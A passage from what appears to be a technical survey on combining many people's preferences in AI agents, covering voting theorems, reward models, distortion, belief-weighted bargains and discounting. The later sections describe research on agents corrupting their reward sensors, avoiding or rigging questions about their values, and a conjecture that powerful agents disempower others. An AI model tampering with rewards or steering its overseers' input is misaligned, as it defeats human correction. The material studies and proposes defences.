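Using utilities relaxes Arrow's assumption that the rule uses only rankings. Suppose person 1 gives farms, the reserve and the reservoir utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, person 2 gives them 0, 1 and 0.2, and person 3 gives them 0.6, 0 and 1. Their rankings still form the cycle, but the totals are 1.6, 1.9 and 1.2, so the sum ranks the reserve first. Comparing the totals for two plans requires only people's utilities for those two, so the sum still satisfies a version of independence.

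The utilities also have to be comparable between people. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if everyone has a utility function but nobody can compare the functions' units or levels. Scaling each function to the same range makes them comparable, but it breaks independence, because a person's best and worst options then set the units for that person's other options. When the agent used equal ranges, deleting the reservoir therefore changed its choice between farms and the reserve.

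### Eckersley's case against a single ranking

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, partly because they can treat people's preferences as comparable. He is more worried about impossibility theorems in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people exist. Those theorems hold even if everyone's welfare is known and comparable.

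The simplest of these theorems, which Eckersley takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be shown with four populations.

| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| H | 10 people at 100 |
| H+ | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 people at 1 |
| E | 1,010 people at 2 |
| E+ | 1,010 people at 3 |

Four intuitive conditions rank them in a circle:

- H+ is at least as good as H, because everyone in H gains and the extra people have lives worth living.
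- E is at least as good as H+, because it removes a large inequality and even has slightly more total welfare.
- E+ is better than E, because it has the same number of people, all better off.
- H is at least as good as E+, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living.

No complete, transitive ranking can meet all four conditions. Adding up welfare violates the last condition, and some philosophers accept that result. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such answer into a powerful system while people disagree so much about which condition to abandon. He proposes making the system's objective uncertain and describes two ways to do so.

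An objective can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, but Eckersley proves that leaving just one pair in the cycle unranked does not avoid the contradiction. If the agent accepts every other ranking in the cycle, transitivity ranks the last pair too, and the result is the opposite of what its condition requires. At least two of the conditions must therefore remain uncertain.

An objective can also assign a probability to each ranking. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link, so the links' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. In a circle of $n$ links, at least one condition therefore has a probability of $1/n$ or more of being false. For the four populations, that probability is at least 25 per cent.

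Leaving pairs unranked creates a problem for an agent that makes several choices in a row. Suppose it ranks E below E+ and E+ no higher than H, but cannot rank H+ against either H or E. It may move from H to H+ and later from H+ to E, since it does not rank either move as a change for the worse. It would then end in a population it considers worse than H. The agent could avoid this by remembering which options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

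The version with probabilities does not help an AIXI-style agent that maximises expected utility. If the agent gives each of four utility functions a 25 per cent probability, it maximises their average, which ranks all four populations and is certain to violate at least one of the conditions. To benefit from the uncertainty, the agent needs a different decision rule. Eckersley suggests, among other options, that it take the action most likely to be best only if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. But the person's answers can also form a cycle, and some situations leave no time to ask.

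Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. An agent unsure whether people want farms or a reserve can still expect control of the land to help in both cases. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to let people correct it, but that reason lasts only while it expects to learn from their corrections.

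The population theorem also applies only to comparisons between groups of different sizes, so it is not an objection to adding utilities for a fixed list of people. A and B's conflict with C does not create this kind of circle, but an agent that influences who will be born does have to deal with it.

### One reward model for many people

A single reward model fitted to many people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers ranks the answers by their Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't given to the model as input, such as the identity of the person.

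The model uses the differences between rewards to predict how often each option wins. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best fit makes every option's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. An option with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate, which is the Borda order.

The Borda count takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are wealthy, and that including the information lowers each wealthy user's utility by 0.01 and raises everyone else's by 0.5. Including it would raise average utility by 0.092, but the reward model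 learns to score answers without it higher because most users prefer them.

In some cases, the rewards rank options in the same order as their average utilities, for instance when people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover this order, however many comparisons it has.

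Their partial remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one score. They tested it on data in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. A model that learned distributions, and rated each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution, did so for 13.4 per cent. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Rating an answer by its worst scores is close to applying the minimum rule to different standards of judgement.

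The Borda result assumes that the model can assign any reward to any option. Many theoretical studies instead use linear rewards, which score an option by a weighted sum of its features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that, with linear rewards, the standard method can rank one option above another even though everyone prefers the other. The Borda count never does this, so the failure comes from fitting a restricted function to people who disagree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) studies how large a separate correction to each option's reward would have to be to restore conditions such as respecting unanimous preferences.

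Developers can also choose a different rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training objectives whose best solutions match other classical voting rules, each with its own strengths and violations of voting axioms. Developers who choose an objective are therefore also choosing whose preferences prevail, even if their reasons are purely technical.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

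In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much utility a method can lose by its "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half the achievable average utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose between two options according to the Boltzmann model with reliability $\beta$.

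Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Suppose $\beta=3$ and about 14 per cent of people give option $a$ a utility of 1 and all other options 0. The remaining 86 per cent give $a$ a utility of 0 and every other option 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses $a$, and the majority chooses it slightly less than half the time, so $a$ ties with each of the other options, which also tie with one another. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method can identify $a$ from the data, although its average utility is 0.141 and that of every other option is 0.086.

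By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues show that when there are many options and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Nash learning from human feedback does this by treating the problem as a game between two players. Each player assigns a probability to every option and tries to draw an option that people prefer to the other player's. In the Condorcet cycle, the best strategy is to pick each plan with a probability of one third.

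Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of the Borda count, and hence of an unrestricted reward model, is at most the square of that expression. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved an upper bound of twice the expression, which is lower when $\beta$ is above about 3.8.

| $\beta$ | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Borda limit, 2025 | Borda limit, 2026 |
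|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.66 | 2.75 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 | 10 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because mistakes give information about how much people care. Someone who often picks the worse of two options probably does not care much, while someone who always picks the better one may care a little or a lot. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that with perfectly reliable rankings and no further assumptions, no rule that always picks a single winner has bounded distortion.

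Developers also keep a trained model close to the model they started from. Under this restriction, Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model tends to give. If the two match, the distortion of a version of standard training grows only in proportion to $\beta$.

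All these figures concern average utility, so they don't guarantee anything for a particular group. In the three-future example, X has a distortion of 1, the best possible value, even though C gets nothing.

### From a short list to all computable futures

An agent like AIXI can maximise the average, the minimum, the product or a concave sum of people's utilities over whole histories. If there are finitely many people and each person's utility function is continuous in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, any of these combinations is continuous too, so a best policy exists. Harsanyi's theorem also applies, since it concerns choices under uncertainty and does not depend on how the agent forms its beliefs.

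Absolute rights are harder to include in the objective. For any action, AIXI's mixture gives some weight to an environment in which that action ruins C, so a ban on every risk of pushing C below 0.3 would forbid every action. The designers would have to either set an acceptable probability of violation or give each violation a finite penalty, which a large enough gain to others could outweigh.

To use the Borda count, the designers must also choose a probability distribution over possible futures. The count depends on how often an option beats a random alternative, and infinitely many futures can't all be equally likely to be drawn. If the designers drew them from AIXI's prior, the result would depend on the reference computer. Futures that nobody would consider could then affect whether the farms or the reserve wins, just as the reservoir did in the three-person vote.

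The distortion limits for Nash learning and the Borda count look more promising, because they do not grow with the number of options. Alipour and Goyal show that other rules do much worse. If the agent follows a randomly chosen person's favourite, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of options. But the guarantees for Nash learning and the Borda count assume that people have compared every pair of options many times. In Gölz and colleagues' formula for limited data, with one comparison per person, the error becomes small only when the number of comparisons is well above the square of the number of options, which is more than a trillion comparisons for a million futures. A real system would have to predict most of the answers from features that the futures share, and a reward fitted to such features can reverse even a preference that everyone holds.

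## When people also disagree about facts and about time

Harsanyi's theorem supports a fixed weighted sum of people's utilities only if those people share the same beliefs. If they disagree about facts, the weights have to change as evidence comes in. If they discount the future at different rates, the weights have to change as time passes.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, and neither cares about the cake's colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. The robot sees the cake before dividing it.

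If the robot always shares the cake, each person gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when the cake is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Before they see the cake, both prefer this policy to sharing.

A robot that gives Alice's utility a fixed weight $r$ and Bob's a fixed weight $1-r$ can't follow it. Once the robot has seen the cake, giving it all to Alice is worth $30r$, sharing it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth $30(1-r)$, whatever the cake's colour.

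| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Shares it or gives it to Bob | At most 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Shares it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Shares it or gives it to Alice | 20 to 30 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

No fixed weight lets both people expect 27. At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but one person would still expect no more than 20.

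### How the weights move

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another. Here each principal judges policies by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell work out how such a policy must behave:

1. The robot can pick at random between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex region. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of that region and maximises $w_1E_1[U_1]+w_2E_2[U_2]$ for some weights, where $E_i$ is the expectation under person $i$'s beliefs.
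2. This sum is also the expected utility in an imaginary problem that begins with a hidden coin toss. With probability $w_1$, the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise it works as Bob believes and only his counts.
3. The robot never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Bayes' theorem therefore multiplies each person's weight by the probability that this person's beliefs gave to the observations.

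In the notation used for AIXI, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_i w_i\,P_i(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})\;E_i[U_i\mid h_{<k},a]$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that person $i$'s beliefs assigned to the percepts so far. The agent calculates each person's expected utility using that person's own beliefs, updated on the history, and gives more weight to people whose beliefs predicted the percepts well. If everyone has the same beliefs, the $P_i$ are equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

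If the starting weights are equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, so the robot gives her the whole cake. If each person had been 60 per cent sure, the weights would have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have shared the cake. Betting would then have been worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each person, less than sharing.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which gives an earlier version of the result, also interprets each person's weight as the probability that they are right about both the facts and the values. The agent then works like Dewey's value learner with a pool of belief-and-value pairs. But Critch treats the hidden coin as a fiction. A red cake is evidence that Alice predicts colours well, but it doesn't make her wish for cake more correct than Bob's.

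### What a poor prediction costs

The shift in weights can affect decisions that have nothing to do with the prediction. Ana thinks a dam has a 5 per cent chance of bursting, and Ben thinks the chance is 20 per cent. They start with equal weights, and the agent observes similar dams elsewhere. Each dam that holds multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, and each burst multiplies Ben's relative to hers by 4. After six dams have held, Ana has 74 per cent of the weight. The agent chooses farms over a reserve at 8/11, about 73 per cent, so Ben loses the reserve because of his forecast about dams. This can happen even if his estimate is exactly right, since six dams in a row would then hold 26 per cent of the time.

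The best defence of this result is that Ben would have accepted the terms in advance. In the cake example, Alice expects her final weight to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, up from 0.5, and Bob expects the same for himself. But this defence works only if people understood and accepted the bet. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own in response. Someone the designers just put on the list of principals has not accepted the bet, and may predict badly only because they lacked good information.

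People may also gain by misreporting their beliefs, a problem that Critch leaves open. Suppose Bob tells the robot that he is 70 per cent sure the cake will be red. If it is red, the weights become 0.56 for Alice and 0.44 for Bob, and the robot shares the cake. If it is green, Bob's weight rises to 0.75 and he gets all of it. Bob now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29 by his real beliefs, instead of 27. Alice expects 18, less than if they had agreed to share.

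Pareto-optimality also does not determine the starting weights. Even a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, and Critch notes that two nations would be unlikely to agree on a policy that served only one of them.

### Whose beliefs a universal agent should use

The simplest design computes everyone's expected utility under AIXI's own universal mixture and keeps the weights fixed. With equal weights, the agent always shares the cake, although both owners would prefer the robot that bets. Critch and Russell worry that if joint ownership looks unattractive, nations will build rival systems and race each other.

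But an agent that defers to people's beliefs may ignore what it knows. Suppose its mixture puts the risk of a burst at 8 per cent. With the same utilities as before (10 for a working dam and −90 for a burst), building is then worth 2 to both Ana and Ben. By their own beliefs, it is worth 5 to Ana and −10 to Ben. An agent that uses those beliefs with equal weights gets an average of −2.5 and does not build. Pitis (2023) makes this objection to such bargains in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. When the agent has better information than its principals, judging each utility by its owner's beliefs gives a worse result for the group. The loss is smaller if the agent's knowledge comes from observations, because the agent updates everyone's beliefs on those observations.

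Designers could also give each person a separate universal mixture, with a reference computer that suits that person's beliefs. If translating a program from either computer to the other adds at most 10 bits, no history can have more than $2^{10}$ = 1,024 times as much weight in one mixture as in the other. Evidence then can't change the ratio between the two people's weights by more than that factor, so neither person loses all influence. If translation takes 100 bits, the limit is about $10^{30}$, which gives little protection. Real people's beliefs offer no such protection, so someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens loses all weight permanently.

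### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because each expects the other to lose. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this kind of agreement, which he calls spurious unanimity, should not count. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while the rest value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, mentions a starker case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident.

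Mongin assumes that a preference by itself gives an outside observer no reason to act, so the observer has to look at the reasons behind it. In cases of spurious unanimity, those reasons conflict and support neither building the bridge nor leaving it unbuilt.

The cake example shows what can go wrong if an agent respects such agreement. The bet always produces a total utility of 30, while sharing produces 40. For any single estimate $p$ of the chance of red, Alice's expected utility from the bet is $30p$ and Bob's is $30(1-p)$, which can't both be above 20. The trade looks good to both owners only because they use different probabilities.

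Mongin had earlier proved a related impossibility for an observer who has one set of beliefs and one utility function, and who always respects unanimous preferences. If people disagree enough about both facts and values, the observer must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the unanimity condition, no such observer can exist. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this result because its hidden coin ties each utility function to a set of beliefs, so the agent's utility function depends on what the facts turn out to be.

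Allowing people to be unsure of their own probabilities does not help much. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who regard many probability distributions as possible but some as more plausible than others, and lets the planner leave some options unranked. Unless there is a distribution that everyone considers most plausible, the planner must still ignore somebody, even if people's most plausible beliefs differ only slightly.

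One repair is to respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities as well as the values. Mongin considers this and finds that even shared probabilities can mislead. For example, two people each draw a ball in private from an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, then put it back. Both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. A person would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other ball is probably black. An observer who hears both answers can infer that both balls were white, so the number is even. The two people would have corrected themselves if they had heard each other's answers. An agent should therefore treat people's beliefs as evidence about what they have seen, rather than simply copy a view they all hold.

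*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a different restriction, which respects agreement between people who have the same tastes even if their beliefs differ. With the utilities above, a dam is worth building if the risk of a burst is below 10 per cent. If Ana puts the risk at 5 per cent and Ben at 8, both want the dam, and so would anyone whose estimate lay between theirs, so their agreement does not depend on which of them is right. The cake bet fails this test because Alice and Bob each want the cake for themselves.

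### When a group changes its mind

Different discount rates create a conflict even when everyone agrees about the facts. Suppose a benefit that arrives one step later counts 0.9 times as much to Ana and 0.5 times as much to Ben. They enjoy every benefit equally, and the agent adds up their discounted utilities with equal weights. The agent can provide a benefit of 10 at one step or 12 at the next.

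| When the agent chooses | Total value of 10 | Total value of 12 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, between steps 0 and 1 | 20 | 16.8 | 10 |
| Now, between steps 10 and 11 | 3.50 | 3.77 | 12 |
| At step 10, between steps 10 and 11 | 20 | 16.8 | 10 |

The agent plans to wait for the 12 but takes the 10 when step 10 arrives. Neither Ana nor Ben would switch like this alone, since she would always wait and he would always take the 10. The group's preference reverses because Ben's discounted utility shrinks much faster than Ana's. The first step of delay multiplies the combined value of a benefit by 0.7, but a delay from step 10 to step 11 multiplies it by almost 0.9.

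A compromise discount factor of 0.7 would prevent the reversal, but it can make the agent act against a unanimous preference. Suppose a project adds 48 units of benefit now, removes 140 at the next step and adds 100 at the step after that.

- Ana values it at 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 3.
- Ben values it at 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 3.
- An agent with a factor of 0.7 values it at 48 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −1 and rejects it.

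Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every compromise has this problem. If the members of a group all have different discount factors, a collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time-consistent must follow a single member's preferences. The proof constructs projects like the one above, so it needs more than two periods. With only two, averaging the discount factors can satisfy both requirements.

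Averaging people's discount rates also gives a different result from averaging the values they put on a future benefit. In the first dam example, the benefit of 100 in fifty years was worth about 61 to Ana and 9 to Ben, an average of 35. At the average of their rates, 3 per cent, it would be worth only 23. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated the time preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated the social cost of carbon (the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide) implied by each person's preferences. The average of these costs was six times the cost implied by average preferences.

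### Fixing the goal at the start

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two requirements. One is that the group keeps to its plans. The other is that it ranks possible futures in the same way at every date, as if the clock had just started. Without the second requirement, a group can keep to its plans and still take everybody into account. Person $i$'s weight at step $t$ must then be

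$$w_i(t)=\frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j^{\,t}}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is that person's discount factor. A utility function over whole histories, fixed at the start, produces these weights automatically because it counts each benefit from step 0. At step 10 the agent values waiting for the 12 at about 10.8, so it waits, as it planned.

| Step | Ana's weight | Ben's weight |
|---|---|---|
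| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

On a choice between farms and a reserve that affects only the current step, Ana passes the threshold of 8/11 at step 2. By step 10 the agent acts almost entirely for her.

Millner and Heal defend such weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who always weighs the sisters equally would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. A planner who adds up what each sister gets over the whole period would use the weights that keep the group to its plan.

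That defence is less convincing for people who were not there at the start. Millner and Heal discuss a country that discovers oil and will extract it over several generations. They expect each generation to decide anew how much to extract, based on its own preferences. An agent with a goal fixed at the start would instead keep applying the first generation's weights. Pitis objects that the living should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. The starting date also matters. If the designers switched on the same agent ten steps later, Ben would have half the weight on that day instead of 0.3 per cent.

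If people disagree about both facts and time, the two effects multiply. Person $i$'s weight is proportional to $w_i\,P_i(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})\,\gamma_i^{\,t}$. To keep his share from falling, Ben would have to give 1.8 times as much probability as Ana to what happens at every step, for example 90 per cent when she gives 50 per cent.

### Why the reward needs a memory

Many learning systems use Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Pitis shows why such rewards are not enough, using the example of an agent that chooses between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

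| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent recalculates at the next step with the same weights, it again prefers to play once before working. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table.

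Pitis proves that this is unavoidable with Markovian rewards. Suppose the combined preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, do not reverse over time, and are indifferent between two options whenever every person is. The combined discount factor must then equal every individual's factor, which is impossible if those factors differ. Letting the weights depend on the history avoids the problem. Each weight is multiplied by its discount factor at every step. After the first round of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9, so the agent starts working. The system needs to store only one extra number per objective.

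*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) finds the same need for memory even when two people receive identical rewards. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They could each pay $1 million once to expand it, and then each earn $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

| When they expand | Combined discounted value |
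|---|---|
| At once | $13.0 million |
| After one year | $14.0 million |
| After two years | $14.1 million |
| After three years | $14.0 million |
| Never | $13.5 million |

The best policy is to wait two years, but the hotel looks the same every year until they expand it. An agent that restarts the calculation each year would therefore wait forever. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, to achieve the highest combined value, an agent needs to know only the current state and the number of steps so far. Under mild assumptions, a computer can find such a policy efficiently.

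A utility function over whole histories can include these changing weights. If the designers keep an external reward signal, the device that computes it has to count the steps. A device that receives only the current state of the hotel would send the wrong rewards even if it was programmed with exactly what Alice and Bob wanted.

Pitis also proposes historical discounting, a compromise between keeping to the first plan and starting afresh. At every step, the new weights are $\eta$ times the weights carried over from the past plus $1-\eta$ times the weights a new decision-maker would start with. In one test, the agent's taste gradually shifts from constant play to occasional play. With $\eta=1$, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first decision-maker. With $\eta=0.95$, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every ten steps. The first decision-maker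 loses only about 1 per cent of the value, and the later preferences influence what the agent does.

If the combined discount factor is 0.9, then for Ana and Ben $\eta=0.95$ would keep Ben's weight from falling below about 10 per cent, and the agent would still wait for the 12 at step 10. With $\eta=0.5$, Ben's weight would settle at about 41 per cent, and the agent would abandon its plan and take the 10.

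## Protecting the value inputs from the agent and from the people

Every method of combining utilities needs information about what each person wants. Both the agent and the people who provide this information can influence it. The agent does better if it concludes that people want something easy to achieve, and a person does better if the agent overestimates how much they care.

### Learning whichever goal is easiest

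A value learner treats rewards only as evidence about the correct utility function, but Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter show in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that it can still behave exactly like a reward maximiser. In their example, a chess-playing agent can alter its own reward sensor and considers two utility functions, of which $u_1$ is correct.

| Utility function | Probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
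|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to always read 1. A reward of 1 after a loss fits only $u_2$, so the agent expects to become certain of $u_2$, under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose.

In general, this agent values an action $a$ at

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

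Here $s$ is the resulting state of the world, including the sensor, and $r$ is the reward the agent observes. $B$ is the agent's predictions about states and rewards, and $C$ is its beliefs about utility functions. Once the agent has observed $r$ in state $s$, only functions with $u(s)=r$ remain possible, so the average of $u(s)$ over them is $r$. The sum therefore equals the expected reward.

The remedy is a consistency constraint, which compares two predictions of the reward. $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will show $r$. $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions with $u(s)=r$, which is the probability that an accurate sensor would show $r$. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal for every reward, in every state the action could lead to. If the agent loses with the sensor fixed at 1, $B(1\mid s)$ is 1 but $C(1\mid s)$ is only 1/3, so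 the constraint forbids the action. Losing with an accurate sensor is still allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent no longer prefers losing.

Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action has the simpler value

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

The constraint lets them replace $B(r\mid s)$ with $C(r\mid s)$, and averaging the updated beliefs over the rewards that $C$ predicts then gives back the original $C(u)$. The observed reward drops out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. In their analogy, you should learn whether there is milk from what you see in the fridge, not from deciding to look.

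The theorem assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest and that at least one action satisfies the constraint. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the signal stays honest unless the agent deliberately corrupts it, which they need to conclude that the agent learns the right function. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The constraint removes the motive for tampering, but some tampering is still possible. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position because both predictions are 0 there.

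They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensors: one that was accurate, one that reversed the sign of the reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. The agents could move to any state and considered 10 utility functions. A reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent inferred its prior over utility functions from two states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate, and under most settings its permitted actions all led to accurate sensors. It is still an open question whether an AIXI-style agent could have simplicity-based priors over environments and utility functions that agree closely enough.

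### Conservation of expected ethics

The constraint applies a principle from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). He imagines an agent that assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that it should value cakes and that it should value deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which it should value. Under Dewey's formula, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 and acting at once is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent asks.

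This changes if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and the three deaths are still worth 1.5, so it prefers not to know. Armstrong rules this out with a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

$$E\big[P(u\mid a)\big]=P(u)\quad\text{for every utility function }u\text{ and action }a$$

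The left side is the probability the agent expects, on average, to assign to $u$ being correct after action $a$, and the right side is the probability it assigns now. An agent that is sure the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already.

An agent that meets this condition can still have a reason to avoid asking about values. Suppose it can make three of either cakes or deaths but only one of the other, and will find out which is harder to make before it acts. It expects to be told that the harder option is the right one. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The condition still holds because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be harder to make, which keeps the average probability of each at one half. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are harder to make". He does not know how to build such an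 agent in general, and the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

His alternative is an agent that gets compensation whenever its goal changes. If it expects a utility of 10 from its old goal and 4 from the new one, the switch adds a constant 6, so it has no reason to block the change or to bring it about. But the agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, and it has no motive to preserve the mechanism people use to update its values.

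### Choosing whom to ask

When people disagree, the agent has another way to steer its learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 under the banker's goal and only 1 under the doctor's.

- If the parents are sure to agree, the answer reveals a fact that the child cannot change. The learning process is "uninfluenceable".
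- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing a parent means choosing a goal. The process is "riggable".
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, asking one rather than the other does not make "banker" more likely. The process is "unriggable", but whenever the parents disagree, the goal still depends on whom the child asks.

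An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program should try to make white win or lose, and the program can swap the two outcomes beforehand. Each goal has a probability of one half with or without the swap. But if the same toss also decides which side the program plays, so that it would always be told to win, the program gains by making the swap. It is then always told to lose, which is easier than winning.

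Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy. The agent maximises the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, rather than the reward that person will actually write in an hour. The agent can still forge the message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written.

One experiment compared a standard learner with a counterfactual one in a small grid, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default was to walk to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say.

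| What the parents would say | Standard agent expects | Standard agent gets | Counterfactual agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, unknown in advance | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents and takes the banker's money. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

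The counterfactual agent does well here partly because the designers decided that the mother's answer was the correct one. If Ana and Ben took the parents' places, somebody would have to decide whose answer was correct. Giving each person a separate utility function and a fixed weight avoids that decision. Asking Ana then reveals only Ana's values, and Ben keeps his weight whether or not the agent asks him. The designers would have to set the weights in advance, though, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

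### When the values themselves can change

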